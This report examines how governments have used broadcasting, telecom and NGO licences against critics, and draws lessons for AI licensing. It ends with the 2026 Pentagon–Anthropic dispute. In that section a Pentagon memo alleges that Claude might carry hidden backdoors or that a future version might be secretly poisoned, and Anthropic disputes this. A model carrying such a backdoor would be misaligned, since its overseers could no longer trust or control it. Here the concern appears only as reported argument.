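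Duterte's complaint against ABS-CBN went back to his 2016 campaign, when he said the network had taken his money for advertisements and not shown all of them. In December 2019 he said publicly that he would make sure the network was out. ABS-CBN apologised in February 2020, and Duterte accepted. His spokesman maintained afterwards that the president was neutral and the matter was up to Congress.

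ABS-CBN's 25-year franchise, granted in 1995, lapsed on 4 May 2020 because the House had not voted on any of the bills to renew it. The commission had usually let broadcasters continue while Congress considered their applications, and in March it had told the House that it would do the same for ABS-CBN. But the solicitor general, a Duterte appointee, warned the commissioners that they could be prosecuted if they did. The commission ordered ABS-CBN off the air on 5 May, and the network stopped broadcasting that evening.

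A House committee then held hearings on whether ABS-CBN had broken the rules on foreign ownership, avoided taxes and mistreated workers. These charges were more serious than Klubrádió's missing reports, but officials from the tax and securities agencies testified that they knew of no outstanding violation. The committee rejected the franchise by 70 votes to 11 on 10 July 2020. ABS-CBN laid off thousands of people. It kept making programmes for the internet, cable and other companies' channels, but lost many viewers in places that only its own transmitters had reached.

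The Supreme Court never decided whether the shutdown was lawful. ABS-CBN challenged the commission's order in May, but in August the court dismissed the case as moot because Congress had by then refused the franchise. In January 2022 the commission assigned the network's main frequencies to other companies. One belonged to Manuel Villar, a billionaire ally of Duterte, and another was the broadcasting arm of a church led by Apollo Quiboloy, a close friend of the president.

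Giving the decision to a legislature did not protect ABS-CBN, because the president's allies controlled the legislature. Members did have to hold public hearings and vote on the record, a more open process than RCTV got. But by then the network was already off the air, because the House could shut it down just by not voting before its licence expired.

### RTÜK in Turkey

Turkey began requiring licences from online broadcasters, which had not needed them before. Parliament elects the nine members of the regulator, the Radio and Television Supreme Council (RTÜK), in proportion to the parties' seats, so President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party and its nationalist ally have had a majority. A 2018 law extended RTÜK's powers to the internet, and a regulation of August 2019 set out who would need a licence to broadcast there. The official reason was to treat online services like ordinary broadcasters,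 a respectable aim, and other European governments have also written rules for streaming services such as Netflix. But in Turkey, many viewers had moved online because the government's supporters owned most of the large television channels.

In February 2022 Turkey's broadcasting regulator, RTÜK, gave the foreign news organisations Deutsche Welle, Voice of America and Euronews 72 hours to apply for licences for the videos on their Turkish-language websites. RTÜK dropped its demand on Euronews after Euronews changed its site, but the other two refused to apply. Deutsche Welle argued that applying would mean accepting censorship, because a licence would oblige it to delete whatever RTÜK considered inappropriate.

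RTÜK then went to a criminal court in Ankara, which blocked both websites on 30 June 2022. The court acted quickly, unlike those that dealt with RCTV and Klubrádió, but it did so at the regulator's request. Readers could still get around the block with software that hides their location, and Deutsche Welle published instructions. The two organisations' offence was operating without a licence, not breaking a content rule, so RTÜK did not have to object publicly to anything they had reported.

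### Effects on elections

A ruler who closes a critical station wants fewer people to hear criticism, and there is good evidence that critical television can change votes. *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), by Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national channel independent of the government and about a quarter of the population could not receive it. The paper compared places that could receive NTV with similar places that could not, a difference that depended largely on where old transmitters happened to stand. Access to NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points.

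The Kremlin ended NTV's independence without using a licence. The police arrested its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, in 2000, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel the next year. The European Court of Human Rights later found that one purpose of his detention was to make him sell his company to the state.

Closing RCTV appears to have lost Chávez votes, although the Russian result might suggest that he would gain them. Viewers can get angry about losing a channel they like. Cable subscribers lost RCTV only briefly, but more than 60% of the population had a television and no cable. Kronick and Marshall used this difference to compare precincts where most households lost RCTV with precincts where most kept it, in five large states and the capital district, before and after May 2007. Vote shares in the two groups had moved in parallel until then. Over the next four elections,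 the precincts where most households had lost RCTV voted about two points more against Chávez than the others. Among voters who lost the channel, his support fell by an estimated three to four points relative to those who kept it.

The backlash against Chávez seems to have been mainly about losing RCTV's programmes. It was strongest where people had been most likely to watch the channel. In surveys, people in areas that lost it came to think worse of Chávez but not of the economy or Venezuelan democracy. In December 2007 he lost a referendum on changing the constitution by about 1.4 points, the only national vote he ever lost. A backlash of this size could have decided such a close result, though the estimate is an average over four elections and doesn't include the effects that reached everyone.

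The loss of critical news probably did help Chávez a little. Knight and Tribin (2022), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, compared parts of Venezuela that could still receive Globovisión, another opposition channel, with parts that lost opposition television completely. Viewers avoided the government's replacement for RCTV, and more of them watched Globovisión where it was available. Support for Chávez fell in those places relative to places without it. Kronick and Marshall found the same pattern, with a weaker backlash where Globovisión was unavailable. So critical television reduced Chávez's vote, as it had reduced the government's vote in Russia, but among people who lost RCTV, anger at losing it had a larger effect.

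Chávez also gained from changes in coverage on the remaining channels. Kronick and Marshall used language models to classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts from 2006 to 2009. After RCTV closed, its main competitors, Venevisión and Televen, became more favourable to the government relative to Globovisión. They also spent less time on crime and domestic policy and more on foreign news. Cable subscribers saw these changes too, so comparing precincts can't show how many votes the changes gained Chávez, but they may have made up for the backlash.

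Kronick and Marshall think RCTV's competitors changed their coverage because they no longer had to keep up with its reporting. If the closure had frightened all journalists, they argue, newspapers should have shifted in the same way, but they did not. Newspapers don't need a broadcasting licence, however, so this comparison can't rule out that television stations changed because they feared losing theirs. The Committee to Protect Journalists found in *Static in Venezuela* that the threat of non-renewal had led some outlets to cut back on critical programmes. That would be anticipatory compliance, although both explanations could be partly right.

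Kronick and Marshall's model may also explain why Chávez threatened the channels for five years before acting in 2007. In the model, a leader gains more from closing a critical station when a friendly one is there to take its viewers, and loses more when the critical station's entertainment is popular. Until 2004 both big channels opposed Chávez, so closing one would have sent many of its viewers to the other. A ruler thinking of blocking a popular chatbot might likewise wait until voters had a pro-government substitute they liked nearly as much.

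### The method and its variations

The four governments used many of the same techniques, but none of the cases has all of them.

| | RCTV | Klubrádió | ABS-CBN | Foreign broadcasters in Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Yes, after 20 years | Yes, after 7 years | Yes, after 25 years | No, they had no licence to expire |
| Trivial breach | No, the formal decision cited none | Yes, missing reports and errors in a bid | No, the alleged breaches were serious but unproven | No, they refused to apply at all |
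| Selective enforcement | Yes, four other stations got renewals | Disputed, since other stations also lost renewals | Yes, others could usually continue while they waited | Unclear, since Euronews escaped by changing its site |
| Friendly replacement | Yes, a state channel | Disputed, Spirit FM | Yes, companies of Duterte's allies | No |
| Licence extended to new media | Partly, through new rules for cable | No, it continues online | No, it continues online and on cable | Yes, to video on websites |

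The expiry date let officials deny that they had taken anything away. Venezuela's minister said that time had run out, and the Hungarian authority insisted that it had not "stripped" Klubrádió of a frequency that the station had never owned. An expiry date also puts the burden on the broadcaster, which has to stop broadcasting if nobody makes a decision.

Selective enforcement is the best evidence of a political motive, but it is also the hardest to establish. It was fairly clear in Venezuela, where five television concessions ended on the same day and only the most critical of the large channels lost its frequency. A government can answer the charge by listing other refusals, as Hungary did. A strict rule that catches a dozen stations looks impartial, but officials can still favour some of those stations at the next step.

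These cases can't show how often licensing leads to abuse, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Many leaders with the same powers leave critical stations alone, perhaps because they fear a backlash like the one in Venezuela. The broadcasters in all four countries also kept some of their audience by other means, at least for a time.

Broadcasting licences differ from frontier AI licences because frequencies are scarce. A broadcasting regulator always has to turn some applicants down, and taking a frequency from one company makes room for another. Licensing one AI model doesn't prevent an authority from licensing another, so an AI authority could not claim that it needed a critic's licence for someone else. It would have to give a reason related to the model itself.

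The other difference, how often approval is needed, would help a ruler. RCTV's concession lasted 20 years and ABS-CBN's franchise 25, so Chávez and Duterte had to wait for their opportunities. An AI developer may release several models a year. If each needs approval, a ruler who wants something from the company would have to wait only a few months for its next application.

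## How have telecom licences and NGO registration been used to control rivals?

Phone companies and charities, like broadcasters, often need a government's permission to operate. Governments have used telecom licences to keep out a competitor, eavesdrop on customers and switch off the internet during elections. They have also used registration and funding rules against non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as human-rights groups and election monitors, which can embarrass a ruler even though they don't run for office.

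### Econet's fight for a licence in Zimbabwe

In 1993 the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa wanted to start a mobile phone company, Econet, but the state-owned Posts and Telecommunications Corporation (PTC) had a legal monopoly on telephones. Masiyiwa went to court and lost in 1994, according to Nehanda Radio's *Billionaire Strive Masiyiwa recalls 1993 rejection and landmark legal battle in Zimbabwe*. He then brought a constitutional case, arguing that people without telephones could not express themselves freely. In August 1995 the Supreme Court agreed and found PTC's monopoly unconstitutional.

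Econet began hiring staff and getting local permits for its network, according to the press-freedom group MISA. But on 5 February 1996 President Robert Mugabe issued a decree that required private companies to get a licence from the communications ministry before building a mobile network. Mugabe told *Newsweek* that he was not out to get Masiyiwa and wanted other companies to have an equal chance, according to The Insider's *Resisting political corruption*, a history of the dispute. Giving other companies an equal chance would be a good reason for a licensing rule, but Zimbabwe had no licensing board yet, so the decree effectively restored PTC's monopoly until the government created one.

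Mugabe's party had announced that it would start its own mobile service, and bought equipment on credit from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Masiyiwa got a court injunction against the use of the equipment, and Ericsson hurriedly shipped it out of the country. By Masiyiwa's own account, officials who favoured better-connected competitors also demanded bribes.

In 1997 the Supreme Court ordered the government to license Econet, which opened its network in mid-1998. Hartman and Werhane note in a business case about Econet that PTC by then had a two-year lead in mobile phones and much of the corporate market. The government had also decided to license a third operator, Telecel, which had links to government supporters. The Insider quotes a newspaper's complaint that officials had called a third network technically impossible when Masiyiwa wanted to run it.

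Econet obeyed the decree by not launching without a licence, but it kept suing for one. It risked less by annoying the government than an established operator would have, because it had no licence to lose. It was also lucky that Zimbabweans still wanted mobile phones in 1998. Two years later it was the biggest company in the country, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How one entrepreneur beat corruption*. A frontier AI model, by contrast, would be obsolete long before a five-year dispute ended.

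### Russia's access to phone networks

Under Russia's SORM system, every mobile operator must install equipment that gives the security services direct access to all its customers' calls. Officers operate the equipment from a remote terminal, and the rules require it to hide the data from the operator's employees. Operators must also keep subscriber records for three years in databases that the secret services can search remotely. In many democracies, by contrast, police who want to tap a phone have to show the phone company a court order, and the company then sets up the tap. *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes the Russian system in detail.

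Russian law requires officers to get a judge's permission for a wiretap, but they don't have to show it to the telecom company. In 2008 Moscow's city council discussed a proposal to make officers show it when they asked for information about subscribers. The Federal Security Service (FSB) and the interior ministry replied that the judges' decisions were classified, and the proposal failed.

Phone companies install the wiretapping equipment because they can't stay in business otherwise. The journalists Andrei Soldatov and Irina Borogan reported in 2013 that operators without it would get a warning, then a fine, and could eventually lose their licences. Once the equipment is installed, a company can't refuse an unlawful tap, because its staff don't know which calls the officers are listening to.

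Roman Zakharov, who used several mobile operators, asked a Russian court to have SORM, the interception equipment on their networks, removed. The court dismissed his claim because he could not prove that the operators had passed on his calls, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court* (2016). Customers had almost no way to get such proof, since even the operators could not see which calls were tapped. On 4 December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights held that the system violated the right to private life, without requiring Zakharov to show that anyone had listened to his calls. Later that month Russia passed a law that let its Constitutional Court declare such rulings unenforceable, and SORM stayed in place.

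A frontier AI authority could create something similar if it made developers give officials a permanent connection to their users' conversations. Officials could defend this as a way to catch people trying to make weapons, and it might well catch some. But a developer that could not see the officials' searches would have no way to object if they started looking up journalists.

### Telenor in Myanmar

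Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. A military junta is not a hybrid regime, but the case is useful because so much is now public about how the company made its decisions. Much of it is in the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025). The contact point is a public body that hears complaints about how Norwegian companies behave abroad. It can make recommendations but not impose penalties.

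Myanmar's authorities had asked Telenor for customers' records long before the coup, often to investigate serious crimes. These records showed details such as whom a customer had called, but not what they said. Telenor received 70 requests in 2019 and complied with 86% of them. In 2020 it received 97 and complied with 94%. In 2021 it received 153, and after the coup it complied with every request. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that Telenor had handed over data on about 1,300 customers. The contact point could not establish what happened to particular people as a result, but thought the records had probably helped the army identify and persecute opponents.

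Telenor bought, installed and tested equipment for listening to live calls, as the authorities demanded, but refused to turn it on. Using it would have broken European sanctions and the company's own rules. Telenor later conceded that it would probably have turned the equipment on if the army had threatened its employees.

Telenor said it handed over the records mainly because it feared for those employees. The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they risked "imprisonment, torture or the death penalty". In Telenor's *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data*, the head of its Asian business said that local law and the terms of the licence required the company to store the data, even if it gave the licence back. Telenor also told the contact point that the army would probably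 have noticed a deletion before it was complete.

Telenor needed the authorities' permission even to leave the Myanmar market. It considered giving up its licence or switching off the network, but decided that a sale would do the least harm. In July 2021 it agreed to sell the business for $105 million to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The authorities then insisted on a local majority owner, and M1 found one that was close to the army. While Telenor waited for approval, its managers could not leave the country without the authorities' consent. The sale went through in March 2022, giving the new owners the listening equipment.

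The contact point concluded that Telenor had been wrong to systematically put its own employees first, and that it should have had a plan for leaving before the coup. In September 2026, Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters while investigating whether it had aided crimes against humanity and violated sanctions. The same week, a Norwegian court allowed a class action on behalf of at least 1,253 people, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor denies owing them compensation and appealed in October (Cedar News' *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026)).

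AI developers in a democracy are unlikely to face threats to their employees' lives. But a developer whose own government controlled its licence would lack the outside pressure Telenor faced as a Norwegian company. Norway's government and courts could hold Telenor to account for obeying Myanmar's army. The developer also could not escape by selling one foreign branch, as Telenor did.

### Shutdowns in Egypt and Uganda

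In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered mobile operators to suspend service in some areas and then to shut down their networks completely. Vodafone, which had over 28 million subscribers there, shut down its network on 28 January. It restored calls the next day and data services on 2 February. *Corporate Responsibilities in Times of Civil Unrest* (Marsden, 2011) describes how the authorities also made operators send political text messages. One urged "honest and loyal men" to confront "traitors and criminals".

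Vodafone thought it was legally required to comply with Egypt's shutdown order. Egypt's telecom law let the regulator take control of networks for national security, which the government itself defined, and suspend the licence of any operator that disobeyed, according to *CLFR*, the Global Network Initiative's summary of the law. No court oversaw the use of this power. Operators' managers also faced prison if they refused, according to ESMT Berlin's *Vodafone in Egypt*. Vodafone also said that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and that restoring it would then have taken much longer.

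Marsden accepts that Vodafone probably had little alternative to the shutdown, and sees its quick recovery as evidence for the practical argument. But he thinks the company should at least have sought a meeting with the authorities to explain its concerns. Salil Tripathi of the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, suggested that a company could ask for written orders and the reasons for them, and warn its customers. Another operator, Mobinil, made clear that the text messages it sent came from the interior ministry. Vodafone took about ten days to complain publicly about the messages.

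Mubarak resigned on 11 February despite the shutdown. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in 2014 that it had helped the protests spread through Cairo, because people who couldn't get news at home went out to look for it. If he is right, the shutdown caused a backlash like the one over RCTV, but Egypt was already in revolt, so it is hard to know what would have happened with the internet on.

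Uganda's shutdowns have been more methodical. On the evening before the presidential election of 14 January 2021, the Uganda Communications Commission ordered operators to suspend all internet gateways, which connect the country to the rest of the internet. *Ugandans digitally blind as internet is shut down during elections* (Tumwesigye, 2021) reported that MTN Uganda, one of the largest operators, said it had complied in accordance with its licence. MTN had given the same reason for blocking social media shortly before, in its *MTN Statement* (2021), and had promised to try to limit the disruption.

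An NGO sued the regulator and three operators over the internet shutdown during Uganda's 2021 general elections. The High Court dismissed the case in 2022. The judge held that the Constitutional Court had already settled the matter and that any such application belonged there (Watchdog Uganda's *Government was right to shut down internet during 2021 general elections* (2022)).

The regulator ordered another shutdown on 13 January 2026, two days before the next election and a week after publicly saying it would not. It cited misinformation, electoral fraud and incitement to violence. These can be real dangers in an election, but a shutdown also makes it harder for observers and the opposition to report fraud. The order exempted banks, hospitals and the electoral commission's systems. Any operator that could not fully carry out the order had to turn off its entire internet service, and those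 that disobeyed risked fines and suspended licences, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

The blackout lasted a little over four days. MTN and Airtel, the biggest providers, reportedly lost between $6.4 million and $6.7 million in data revenue, according to the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026). Losing a national licence would cost companies of their size far more. Ugandans couldn't easily switch to satellite internet, because Starlink had disabled its service on 1 January at the regulator's request.

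### How NGO registration works as a licence

An NGO usually has to register before it can open a bank account, sign a lease or hire staff in its own name. Registration is a formality in many countries, but it works as a licence where officials can refuse it, let it expire or withdraw it. Some governments also require NGOs to get permission to accept money from abroad. In a poor country, a human-rights group may not survive without that permission, because few people there can afford to support it.

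Governments have reasonable arguments for these rules. Most democracies ban foreign donations to political parties, and an NGO that campaigns on political questions can have a similar influence. Some NGOs exist mainly to collect grants. Foreign donors' priorities may also differ from those of the people they are trying to help.

The timing of the laws suggests that rulers often have political reasons as well. "Hands Off My Regime!" (2016), by the political scientists Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted new restrictions on foreign funding from 1993 to 2012. The probability of a new restriction was 6.7% higher when a country received about 2.7 times as much foreign aid, and the association was stronger after a competitive election. These correlations could reflect other differences between countries that receive more aid and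 those that receive less, but they fit the idea that governments restrict NGOs after an election has frightened them.

### Ethiopia's 10% limit

In Ethiopia's 2005 election, the opposition did much better than the government expected. It disputed the result, and security forces killed nearly 200 people in the protests that followed. NGOs had helped to educate voters and observe the vote. In January 2009 parliament passed the Charities and Societies Proclamation, which made every NGO register again.

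The law barred any group that got more than 10% of its funds from abroad from working on human rights, democracy, gender equality, children's rights, conflict resolution or the justice system. Such a group could still use foreign money to dig wells or run a clinic. The government argued that political rights belonged to citizens, who should organise and pay for campaigns about them themselves. But a group working on the restricted issues that could raise only $9,000 a year in Ethiopia could accept no more than $1,000 from abroad. The Ethiopian Human Rights Council, a leading independent monitor of abuses, closed nine of its twelve offices, according to a 2012 report by Amnesty International.

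Dupuy, Ron and Prakash's case study "Who Survived?" (2015) examined which organisations remained after the law took effect. Most local human-rights groups disappeared, as did most "briefcase" NGOs, which had existed largely on paper to attract grants. Many survivors had renamed themselves or switched to work that the law still allowed foreigners to fund. For example, a group that used to teach women their legal rights might stop the legal teaching and describe the same women as beneficiaries of a development project.

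The closure of briefcase NGOs partly supports the government's case, and a study of one country can't show exactly how many groups would have closed anyway. But a rule aimed only at fraud would not have affected honest organisations differently depending on whether they worked on clinics or courts.

### Russia's "foreign agents"

Russia passed its "foreign agent" law in July 2012, after large protests over the parliamentary election of December 2011 and Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. An NGO that received any foreign money and engaged in "political activity" had to register as a "foreign agent", print that label on everything it published, and undergo extra audits. In Russian the phrase suggests a spy. Officials compared the law with the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, but the American law covers people who act for a foreign principal, while the Russian one required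 no proof that the donor had influenced the NGO.

Almost no groups agreed to call themselves foreign agents, so in 2014 the justice ministry got the power to add them to the register without their consent. The law counted most attempts to influence government policy, or public opinion about it, as "political activity". Dynasty, a foundation that paid for scientific research and popular science books, closed after the ministry listed it in 2015. Its money came from its Russian founder, Dmitry Zimin, who kept it in foreign accounts.

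Parliament then extended the law step by step to cover more people.

| Year | Main extension |
|---|---|
| 2012 | NGOs with foreign money that engage in "political activity" |
| 2017 | Foreign media outlets |
| 2019 | Individuals who spread such outlets' material and receive foreign money |
| 2020 | Other individuals and unregistered groups that engage in political activity |
| 2022 | Anyone "under foreign influence", even without foreign money |

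Russia's 2022 foreign agent law includes persuasion in its definition of foreign influence, so a journalist could be designated a foreign agent without receiving any foreign money. Penalties also increased over time and came to include prison for repeat violations.

The law also gave the state a formal reason to close organisations. In December 2021 Russia's Supreme Court dissolved Memorial, which had documented Soviet repression since the late 1980s, for failing to put the label on some of its material. The breach was about as minor as Klubrádió's missing reports. But a prosecutor also made a complaint unrelated to labelling, telling the court that Memorial had created a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state.

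The European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of 73 Russian NGOs in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* in June 2022. Many of them had already closed, and Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, three months earlier.

### India's permits for foreign funding

India has required NGOs to get permission for foreign money since 1976, and the present Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act dates from 2010. Unlike Russia's law, it openly creates a licence. A registration lasts five years, and the home ministry can suspend it, cancel it or refuse to renew it. Amendments in 2020 made every registered group receive its foreign money through one bank branch in New Delhi, banned groups from passing the money on to other NGOs, and allowed suspensions of up to 360 days.

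By 2024 the ministry had cancelled more than 20,000 registrations. Many of the organisations had failed to file annual returns, and some had stopped working years before, so the total doesn't show how many critics the government wanted to silence. But a political cancellation is harder to notice among so many routine ones.

Some cancellations are hard to explain as routine. In 2015 the ministry cancelled the registration of Greenpeace India, which had campaigned against coal mines. In January 2024 it cancelled the registration of the Centre for Policy Research, a respected think tank that had sometimes criticised the government. It objected partly that the centre had used foreign money to publish on current affairs, which is a large part of what think tanks do. In December 2021 it refused to renew the registration of the Missionaries of Charity, the order that Mother Teresa founded, citing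 unspecified "adverse inputs". It restored the registration within two weeks, after an outcry in India and abroad.

Indian courts have given NGOs some protection. One rule let the government treat a group as political, and so bar it from foreign money, if it supported public causes through strikes or road blockades. In 2020 the Supreme Court limited the rule to groups involved in party politics. But two years later the court upheld the 2020 amendments and ruled that nobody had an absolute right to receive foreign donations.

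### Why governments use paperwork instead of violence

A government that wants to stop an NGO can also arrest or kill its staff, and many do. In "The Assault on Civil Society" (2022), Suparna Chaudhry studied how governments choose between violence and what she calls administrative crackdown, meaning legal barriers that make it harder for NGOs to form, get funding or campaign. She used a new data set covering all countries from 1990 to 2013, and found that more than 130 had repressed NGOs in some way.

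Governments tended to use violence against immediate threats, such as street protests, and legal barriers against slower ones, above all the possibility that NGOs would help the opposition in a future election. Chaudhry attributes this pattern to the risks of violence, which may bring more people onto the streets, damage the government's legitimacy and expose it to penalties under human-rights treaties. A registration rule takes longer to work, but it attracts less attention and keeps working after the protests end.

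The data don't show each government's motives, and a law aimed at fraud may look the same in a data set as a law aimed at critics. The results are still consistent with accounts of autocratic legalism by Scheppele and others. They also suggest that a ruler would be most interested in AI licensing well before an election, when slow methods still have time to work.

### Conditions and vague categories

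RCTV and Klubrádió lost their frequencies when officials refused to give them new rights to broadcast. In the telecom and NGO cases, governments often gained more by attaching conditions to permission than by refusing it. Russia needed its phone companies to stay in business so that it could intercept their customers' calls. Telenor kept its licence while it handed over records, and Ethiopian NGOs could stay open if they gave up human rights work. A condition is also less likely to anger the public than a refusal, because customers keep the service they like and may not know about the condition.

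The Russian and Indian laws depended on terms such as "political activity" and "political nature", and Egypt's telecom law on "national security". The scope of such terms tends to widen because people change what they do to stay outside it. When Russian NGOs gave up foreign grants or closed and their staff carried on as individuals, parliament extended the law to individuals. Each step looked small compared with the existing law. This widening isn't inevitable, since India's Supreme Court narrowed one of the terms, and these cases are well known partly because the terms widened so much.

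An exact rule can also do harm. Ethiopia's 10% limit on foreign funding left little doubt about what was allowed, but it still destroyed most of the country's human-rights groups. Because the limit was precise, people could easily see its purpose and argue about it. An AI law could rarely be so exact, because nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance.

Some restrictions have ended. Hungary repealed a 2017 law on foreign-funded NGOs after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020, although in 2023 it created a new office to investigate foreign influence. According to CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026), Mozambique's Constitutional Council held in July 2026 that a government needs lawful authority to order an internet shutdown before it can try to justify one.

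Ethiopia went furthest. Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018 after years of protests, and in February 2019 parliament replaced the 2009 law with one that removed the 10% limit and let NGOs work on any lawful cause. But the new law kept a regulator that could suspend them, and in late 2024 the regulator suspended several human-rights groups, including the Ethiopian Human Rights Council, which it accused of straying into politics. It lifted the suspensions a few months later.

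## What has the US government done with its power over AI releases in 2026?

No US law requires a company to get a licence before it releases an AI model. Even so, in 2026 the federal government kept some of the most capable models from the public for a time, using export controls against Anthropic and a request to another developer. It also tried to exclude Anthropic from government work. That dispute was about buying AI rather than releasing it, but it went to court, so the public knows much more about why the government tried to exclude Anthropic than about why it imposed the export controls.

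### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best source on the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

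In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI would make possible. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon as secretary of war, called these concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on 24 February 2026, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. Hegseth's argument is a serious one, since voters can remove the people who run the army but not the people who run Anthropic.

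Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

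The next afternoon President Donald Trump wrote on social media that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also banned everyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company that served the Pentagon from renting servers to Anthropic. Within about a day, OpenAI had an agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

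### The reasons for the designation

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. Congress passed it because it feared attacks through the global technology industry. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lists similar dangers but defines the risk more broadly, to include the possibility that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product.

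The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also objected to the company's contract terms and to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

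As an example, Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a real operation, which made Michael doubt whether the software would keep working when the army needed it. Press reports that Anthropic gave to the court connected the incident with the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the appeals court's later ruling. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

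Anthropic also said that it could not interfere with Claude during an operation. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. To change anything, the company has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

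The announcements had effects well beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them afraid of the consequences of continuing to work with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

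### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The 2018 act sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed one case there and brought its other claims before Lin in California. By the end of November, the two courts had made four main rulings.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under section 3252 |
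| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | California | Found the measures it had blocked in March unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else. But she found that the government had gone much further to punish Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael finished his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the papers on Tuesday.

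Lin also relied on what officials did after the designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its newest model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the government's stated reasons appeared to be pretexts. She also held that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

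However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, reached a different conclusion under the 2018 act. They read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever, so the company could one day withhold a function that the Pentagon believed it was entitled to.

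The majority agreed that Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety was protected speech, but thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for that speech. They also thought the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's objections after the exclusion because it needed to move quickly, and they did not require it to examine every possible use of Claude before making "a clean break".

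Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to be read alongside "sabotage" and the other words in the list, which describe deliberate and deceptive attacks. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Henderson warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

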